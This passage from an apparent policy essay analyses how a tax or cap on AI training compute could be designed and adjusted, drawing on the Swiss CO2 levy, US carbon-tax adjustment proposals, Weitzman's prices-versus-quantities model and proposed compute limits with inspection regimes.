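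There is also a case for raising the threshold. Frontier models use far more compute than they did in 2024, so a law meant to cover only the most advanced models needs a higher threshold every year. Under the AI Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which could support either approach. Anyone designing a compute tax has the same choice. They can index the tax to effective compute, which keeps a given ability expensive, or set it relative to the current frontier, which lets older abilities become cheap.

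### A rough official factor

The best argument for indexing is that an inaccurate index can still be better than none. Leaving the tax per FLOP unchanged would be right only if algorithms didn't improve at all, and they certainly do. If the true gain in efficiency is threefold a year, any official factor between 1 and 9 brings the tax closer to the right level, in proportional terms, than no index does. A cautious factor of 2 is an improvement whenever the true gain is above about 1.4.

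Statistical offices already make similar adjustments for computers. Since 1985, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has used a computer price index, developed with IBM, that adjusts for quality. Statisticians estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. If a new computer costs the same as an old one but is twice as fast, the index records a fall in price. Governments use price indexes to adjust pensions and tax brackets, even though economists dispute the indexes. In 1996, a commission appointed by the US Senate concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and attributed more than half of that to new products and better quality.

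Over three years, an error of that size adds up to about 3%. The errors in an algorithmic index would be hundreds of percent, and statisticians would have less to work with, because algorithms, unlike computers, have no market prices or listed features. Official indexes can be far off even when prices and specifications are available. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that the US producer price index for microprocessors barely fell in years when quality-adjusted prices were dropping by roughly 40% a year. The official method compared each chip's price with its own earlier price, and Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips.

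Yearly revisions would also be erratic. In the regression of Mertens and colleagues, almost all of the shared gain came between the first and second periods. An office using it would have multiplied the tax by nearly eight at one revision and cut it by 3% at the next. Detecting changes in the trend is no more reliable. In tests on artificial data, the method of Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected a change 38% of the time on average when there had been none.

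Officials could smooth the index over several years and limit how much it can change in any one year. They could also require large developers to train a few small models with a reference method each year, test them on text that only the authority holds, and report the compute they used. These tests would give the pre-training part of the index a firmer basis than public benchmarks do, but the post-training part would still depend on judgement.

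A factor at the low end of the plausible range is the most defensible choice, because too low an index weakens the tax, while too high an index could drive developers away. Assuming fixed budgets, a tax that starts at 100% and is indexed with a factor of 2 would cause a year's delay after about two and a half years. Without an index, the same tax would take until its seventh year. But a factor chosen mainly for caution depends little on measurement, so legislators could write it into the law without creating an index.

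### A tax relative to the largest models

An alternative is to tie the tax to the size of the largest existing models. The idea comes from an online discussion of a proposed tax on training data. Under that proposal, the tax was a model's number of parameters times the amount of its training data times a constant. Since training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, this was close to a tax per FLOP. The constant was set so that the tax on ChatGPT would have been $1 billion, which made the tax on a small model for detecting skin cancer 73 cents. The constant was supposed to be adjusted continuously, but the proposal included no rule for adjusting it.

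One commenter objected that the first company to train a new generation of models creates much more risk than companies that later do the same. The commenter suggested taxing only new models with at least 30% as many parameters as the current leader, in proportion to how far they exceed that threshold. Parameter count is a poor measure because a mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters without using much more compute. But the same rule would work with training FLOP, which the authorities need to count anyway.

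Such a tax needs no benchmark or estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and its threshold rises automatically as frontier training compute grows. A developer that wants to lead would always pay the tax. But if training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a run as large as today's largest would fall below the 30% threshold in about nine months, after which anyone could repeat it untaxed.

The tax doesn't grow heavier as algorithms improve, though. If the rate on frontier runs always equals 100% of the price of compute, the delay stays at about three months, as with any percentage tax. Better algorithms also let developers do more below the threshold. With a threefold gain each year, a run just under 30% of the size of today's largest run could match that run's ability in about 13 months, and with a sixfold gain in about eight. A steep rate might persuade every developer to stay below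 the threshold. The largest run would then stop growing, but abilities would keep improving as fast as algorithms allowed.

Officials could close this gap by defining the leader by ability instead of FLOP, but they would need the same benchmarks as before. They would also have to decide whose models count. If foreign models count, the threshold rises whenever a foreign competitor trains a larger one, and domestic developers pay less just as they fall behind. That might make the tax easier to keep in place, but the tax would also be weakest during a race.

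The commenter's reasoning also leaves out the access effect. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability creates a new risk, but careless or malicious groups can later reach the same ability as access widens. A tax that exempts every model well behind the frontier would not slow that spread.

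## Taxes and caps that adjust without measuring algorithms

To index a tax to effective compute, officials need an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. A simpler rule would raise the tax whenever a result, such as the size of the largest training run, passes a planned limit. Officials would not have to work out whether cheaper chips, larger budgets or better algorithms caused the excess. Economists developed rules of this kind for carbon dioxide (CO2), and Switzerland used one for more than a decade.

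### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

Switzerland's levy on heating oil, natural gas and other heating fuels would begin only if emissions in 2006 were less than 6% below their 1990 level, according to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007). They were 4.6% below, so importers had to pay 12 Swiss francs (CHF) per tonne of CO2. Every later increase depended on another limit. The limits from 2012 onwards come from droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012), an unofficial copy of the rules.

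| Year measured | Limit (share of 1990 emissions) | Actual emissions | Rate above the limit | Rate charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 94% | 95.4% | CHF 12 | CHF 12 from 2008 |
| 2007 | 90% | within the limit | CHF 24 | CHF 12 in 2009 |
| 2008 | 86.5% | 88.8% | CHF 36 | CHF 36 from 2010 |
| 2012 | 79% | over the limit | CHF 60 | CHF 60 from 2014 |
| 2014 | 76% or 78% | 78.6% | CHF 72 or 84 | CHF 84 from 2016 |
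| 2016 | 73% or 76% | about 75% | CHF 96 or 120 | CHF 96 from 2018 |
| 2020 | 67% | 69% | CHF 120 | CHF 120 from 2022 |

A small difference in emissions could have a large effect on the levy. According to the figures in Le News' *Big rises in Swiss carbon tax from 1 January 2016* (2015), emissions were only 0.6 percentage points above the higher limit, which raised the levy to CHF 84 instead of CHF 72. Officials first correct the emissions for weather, so a mild winter alone doesn't postpone an increase.

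In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a climate law that included higher taxes. A month later, Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets* reported that the CO2 levy would still rise to CHF 120 because emissions in 2020 had exceeded the limit.

The rule guaranteed that the rate would rise but not that emissions would fall as planned, and they exceeded six of the seven limits. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Fact Sheet on the Impact Assessment and Evaluation of the CO2 Levy* (2018) estimates that the levy cut the emissions it covered by 4.3% to 9.6% in 2015, though the upper figure includes some of the effect of other programmes. The rate increases were probably too small. After 14 years, the levy came to about 30 centimes on a litre of heating oil. It had also reached the legal maximum, and according to the office's *CO₂ statistics* (2026), the law no longer provides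 for increases.

### The American proposals

In 2009 the economist Gilbert Metcalf proposed a carbon tax that would rise at a standard rate each year, and faster whenever total emissions since the tax began exceeded a benchmark. *An Emissions Assurance Mechanism* (Metcalf 2018) specified the rates. The tax would normally rise by 5% a year above inflation, but by 10% if cumulative emissions were above the planned path, and it would stay constant if they were well below it. The planned path would cut energy-related emissions by 45% between 2005 and 2035.

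Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams (2017), in *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax Through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism*, examined the choices such a rule involves. Congress could decide each increase when it came, but then nobody could rely on the increases happening. Congress could also let an agency set the rate, but it has rarely given up that kind of power and the courts might object. The remaining option is to write the formula into the law. Precedents include tax brackets that follow inflation and a tax credit for hybrid cars that depends on how many the manufacturer has already sold.

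Hafstead and colleagues also discuss whether to compare annual or cumulative emissions with the plan. Cumulative totals suit CO2 because it stays in the atmosphere, and they keep one cold winter or recession from moving the tax very much. *Designing and Evaluating a US Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead and Williams, 2020) examines two proposed mechanisms and finds that such rules can make future emissions substantially more certain, though most design choices improve some outcomes and worsen others.

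Metcalf's rates would raise a compute tax far too slowly for AI. If a 100% tax rose to 110% in a year instead of 105%, compute would cost 2.4% more and the frontier would fall about three more days behind.

### What to watch

Of the results a tax could target, the largest training run is the closest to the frontier, and developers would already report their FLOP under a tax on training. But a single developer could exceed the limit and raise the rate for all its rivals. The measure also excludes gains from better algorithms. If the tax held annual growth in the largest run to 2.5-fold while algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year.

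Total chip sales, measured in computing power, are easier to count because few companies make AI chips. But the total also includes chips for inference, so a surge in chatbot use would raise the tax on training, and a developer could move its own chips from inference to training without changing the total.

A capability score would capture progress from every source, but like an index, it would have trouble with hidden models and the choice of benchmarks. It would also make the tax extremely severe. Suppose the score rises with the logarithm of effective compute and the government wants it to rise half as fast. Effective compute could then grow only 3.9-fold a year (the square root of 15) instead of 15-fold. With algorithms improving threefold a year, developers could increase their actual compute by just 29% a year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, halving the score's growth would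 require compute to shrink by about 9% a year, and the rule would keep raising the tax until it did.

### Three years of yearly reviews

Suppose the government chooses the largest training run. A 100% tax begins in January 2027 and halves the largest run a developer can afford, from 100 units to 50. The plan lets the run grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold growth without the tax. Each January, officials divide the actual run by the planned one and multiply the taxed price of compute by the result. With fixed budgets, the first three reviews go as follows:

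| January | Planned run | Run just before the review | New tax rate | Run after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 125 | 250 | 300% | 125 |
| 2029 | 313 | 625 | 700% | 313 |
| 2030 | 781 | 1,563 | 1,500% | 781 |

Each review brings the training run back to its planned size, but a year later it is again twice as large as planned. By January 2030, the frontier would be about a year behind where it would have been without the tax.

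The table assumes that officials measure the run and change the rate on the same day. Swiss officials found in 2013 that 2012 emissions had exceeded the limit, and the levy rose in January 2014. The delay did little harm because heating emissions fell by only about 2% a year. If a compute tax had a similar one-year lag, the largest training run would be four times the plan when the first increase took effect in January 2029, and still twice the plan afterwards.

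The lagging rule could later raise the rate too much. In January 2031 it would use a measurement taken just before the January 2030 increase, so it would not account for that increase's effect. The rate would jump to 6,300% and cut the largest run to half the planned size.

Quarterly reviews would keep the run within about 19% of the plan. But developers don't train a record-breaking model every quarter, so officials would often have no new reading. Frequent reviews would work better with chip sales.

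Another remedy is to write the expected growth into the law, as Metcalf did with his standard 5%. If the taxed price doubled each year in monthly steps of about 6%, the review would only have to correct errors in the forecast. If the untaxed run grew sixfold instead of fivefold, it would be 20% over the plan after a year, compared with 140% without the monthly steps.

Officials wouldn't need to know the price elasticity or pass-through in advance, which is an advantage over a fixed rate because little is known about either. If developers found more money, or chip sellers absorbed part of the tax, the run would exceed the plan and the rate would rise further. If investors withdrew, the run would fall short and the rate would stop rising. However, the legislature would have to accept rates in the thousands of percent.

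### Buying chips and training early

Because the rule is public, developers can see an increase coming. Advance notice helped in Switzerland, where a Federal Office for the Environment survey of about 4,000 companies found that the levy, and particularly its announcement, had prompted many of them to act. Someone choosing a heating system has to consider many years of fuel costs, so a higher expected levy favours a cleaner system today. But a developer that expects a higher tax on chips has a reason to buy more of them before the tax rises.

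Waiting normally saves money, though, because a dollar buys 49% more chip performance a year later. Ignoring interest and the use of the chip in the meantime, buying early is cheaper only if the price with tax would rise by more than 49% over the year. Australia's tobacco increases of 12.5% a year would be far too small, but the yearly doubling in the example would be enough. Performance that cost $60,000 with tax in December 2027 would cost about $80,000 a year later, even though chips had improved.

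Training early is cheaper than waiting only if the price of compute rises by about 350% in a year, enough to cancel progress in both chips and algorithms. A developer that wants to be first wouldn't wait even if waiting were cheaper.

A rush to buy chips before a purchase tax rises could weaken the tax for years, because those chips would escape the increase. A tax on the FLOP that developers perform would still cover computation done on them. During a shortage, factories couldn't supply many more chips, so the rush would mostly raise sellers' profits and move chips to the richest buyers. Barnett raises a similar concern that governments might stockpile chips if they expected a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

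Cumulative benchmarks like Metcalf's would help a little. Chips bought early would still count towards the total that determines the next rate, so the industry as a whole would gain less from rushing. But each company would still gain by buying before its rivals.

### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

Switzerland now plans to rely more on quantity limits. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss climate policy favours incentives over taxes from 2030*, the government wants an additional trading system in which companies need a permit for every tonne they emit and the number of permits falls each year.

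The classic comparison of taxes and caps is Martin Weitzman's paper *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a government knows everyone's costs, it can choose either instrument and get the same result. When costs are uncertain, a tax fixes the price and leaves the amount unknown, while a cap fixes the amount and leaves the price unknown. In Weitzman's basic model, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is:

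advantage = σ² × (C − B) / (2 × C²)

For AI, a government wants restraint, meaning compute that developers give up. C is how steeply the cost of each further unit of restraint rises, B is how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² measures the uncertainty about cost. The tax is better when C is larger than B, and the cap is better when B is larger.

Harm that grows gradually with compute favours a tax, because somewhat more compute than planned does little extra damage, while enforcing an exact amount could block very valuable training. A cap is safer if the danger appears suddenly once models pass some level of ability, since even a small excess could then be disastrous. Job losses are probably closer to the gradual case. People who want to slow the frontier because they fear a catastrophe usually have a sudden danger in mind, although nobody knows at what level of ability it would appear.

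Chip prices are one source of the uncertainty. Suppose officials had set a tax in mid-2024 assuming that performance per dollar would improve by 49% a year. Performance per dollar roughly doubled instead, so developers with fixed budgets would have bought about a third more compute than planned. Under a cap, they would have bought the planned amount, and the permits would have become more valuable.

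### What a FLOP cap leaves open

A cap on FLOP loosens as algorithms improve, but not as chips get cheaper. If a law froze the largest training run at today's size and algorithms improved threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold. The delay would grow by about seven months each year, reaching 21 months after three years, or 17 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. A 100% tax on the price of compute causes a constant delay of about three months, so even a cap that isn't adjusted for algorithmic progress would slow the frontier far more.

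It would also be far more restrictive than any tax in force. If a developer could otherwise afford five times as much compute after a year, a fixed compute budget would hold it back as much as a 400% tax. After three years of the same growth, the equivalent tax would be 12,400%. Hafstead and colleagues call the certainty of a cap "somewhat illusory" because Congress could relax the cap if permits became too expensive.

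Unlike a limit on each run, a cap on everyone's total compute lets a single run grow if companies can trade permits. A developer whose largest run used a tenth of all permits at first could in principle buy the rest from its rivals and train a model with ten times as much compute, while the total stayed the same. A government concerned with frontier models would need the limit on each run.

### A cap-and-trade proposal for AI

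Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a trading system for a different purpose. They want AI companies to compute more efficiently, which would reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. Their system covers only inference, because they fear that a cap on development would be unrealistic and damage research. Large users of compute would receive free allowances, so that they had less reason to move abroad:

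allowances = the company's FLOP × benchmark power per FLOP × assistance factor

The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials could raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations. Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per FLOP and a company performs 1,000 FLOP using only 0.8 units for each. It receives 1,000 allowances and uses 800. It can sell the other 200, save them for a later year or use them to perform another 250 FLOP.

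Since a company's allowances grow with its own FLOP, the system doesn't limit total FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies become more efficient. They also prove that a company would use fewer FLOP than without the system, but they treat its allowance as fixed. If the allowance follows current use, a company exactly at the benchmark receives enough new allowances to cover every FLOP it adds, and the reduction disappears. The proposal is closer to an efficiency standard than a cap, and like a token tax, it would affect frontier training only through developers' income.

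### Limits that fall as algorithms improve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for a worldwide cap on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the same institute would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It would also require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent.

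To keep the same abilities out of reach for three years, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² if algorithms improved threefold a year, to about 5 × 10²¹ if they improved sixfold, and to about 2 × 10²⁰ at the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year.

As the limit falls, inspectors would have to find smaller runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they might check a limit. Data centres would keep a register of what their chips did, and inspectors would confirm enough of it to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. With a lower limit, fewer chip-hours could go unverified.

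Barnett argues that if algorithms keep improving, limits on compute will probably stop working altogether, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. An H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows how long it would take before that was enough:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | Ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today |
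|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.0 years | 10 years |
| 6-fold | 2.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

Barnett's answer is to lower the threshold, monitor smaller clusters and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. He thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small group of people able to advance the frontier, but interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

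The table may be too pessimistic, because a strict limit would slow algorithmic progress. Developers would miss the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found only at large scale, and followers would have no new frontier models to imitate. But better training data could still help small models, and developers could keep learning from the large models that already exist.

### What taxes offer, alone or with a cap

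Legislators can set a tax without deciding how much compute is safe. A developer with an unusually valuable project, perhaps in medicine, can pay the tax and go ahead, whereas a limit on run size would stop the project. A tax also raises money. A cap can do the same if the government auctions the permits, but if it gives them away, the companies keep their value. Enforcement mistakes are also less serious under a tax than under a ban. An authority that overlooks 5% of taxable FLOP loses about 5% of the revenue, but a ban may fail completely if the authority misses one dangerous run.

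Governments can also combine a tax with a cap. *Emissions Certainty Mechanisms* (Hafstead and Williams, 2018) cites work, beginning with Roberts and Spence in 1976, that found hybrid policies more efficient than a pure tax or a pure cap. It lists a tax with a regulatory backstop as one option. For AI, the backstop could be a limit on run size that takes effect only if training runs pass a set size despite the tax.

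Another option is a cap with a minimum price for permits. Suppose a cap allows 100 units of training compute, but a slump in investment leaves developers wanting only 80. Permits would be worthless and the cap would slow nobody. If the minimum price of a permit equaled the price of the compute it covered, each unit would cost twice as much, and developers with fixed budgets would buy only 40.

Carbon markets often add a maximum price, at which the government sells extra permits. This would defeat the purpose of a frontier limit, since developers could buy permits to exceed the cap just when they most wanted to. Without a maximum, the combined price of compute and permits could rise about fivefold a year relative to the price of compute alone, and developers would press the legislature to raise the cap.
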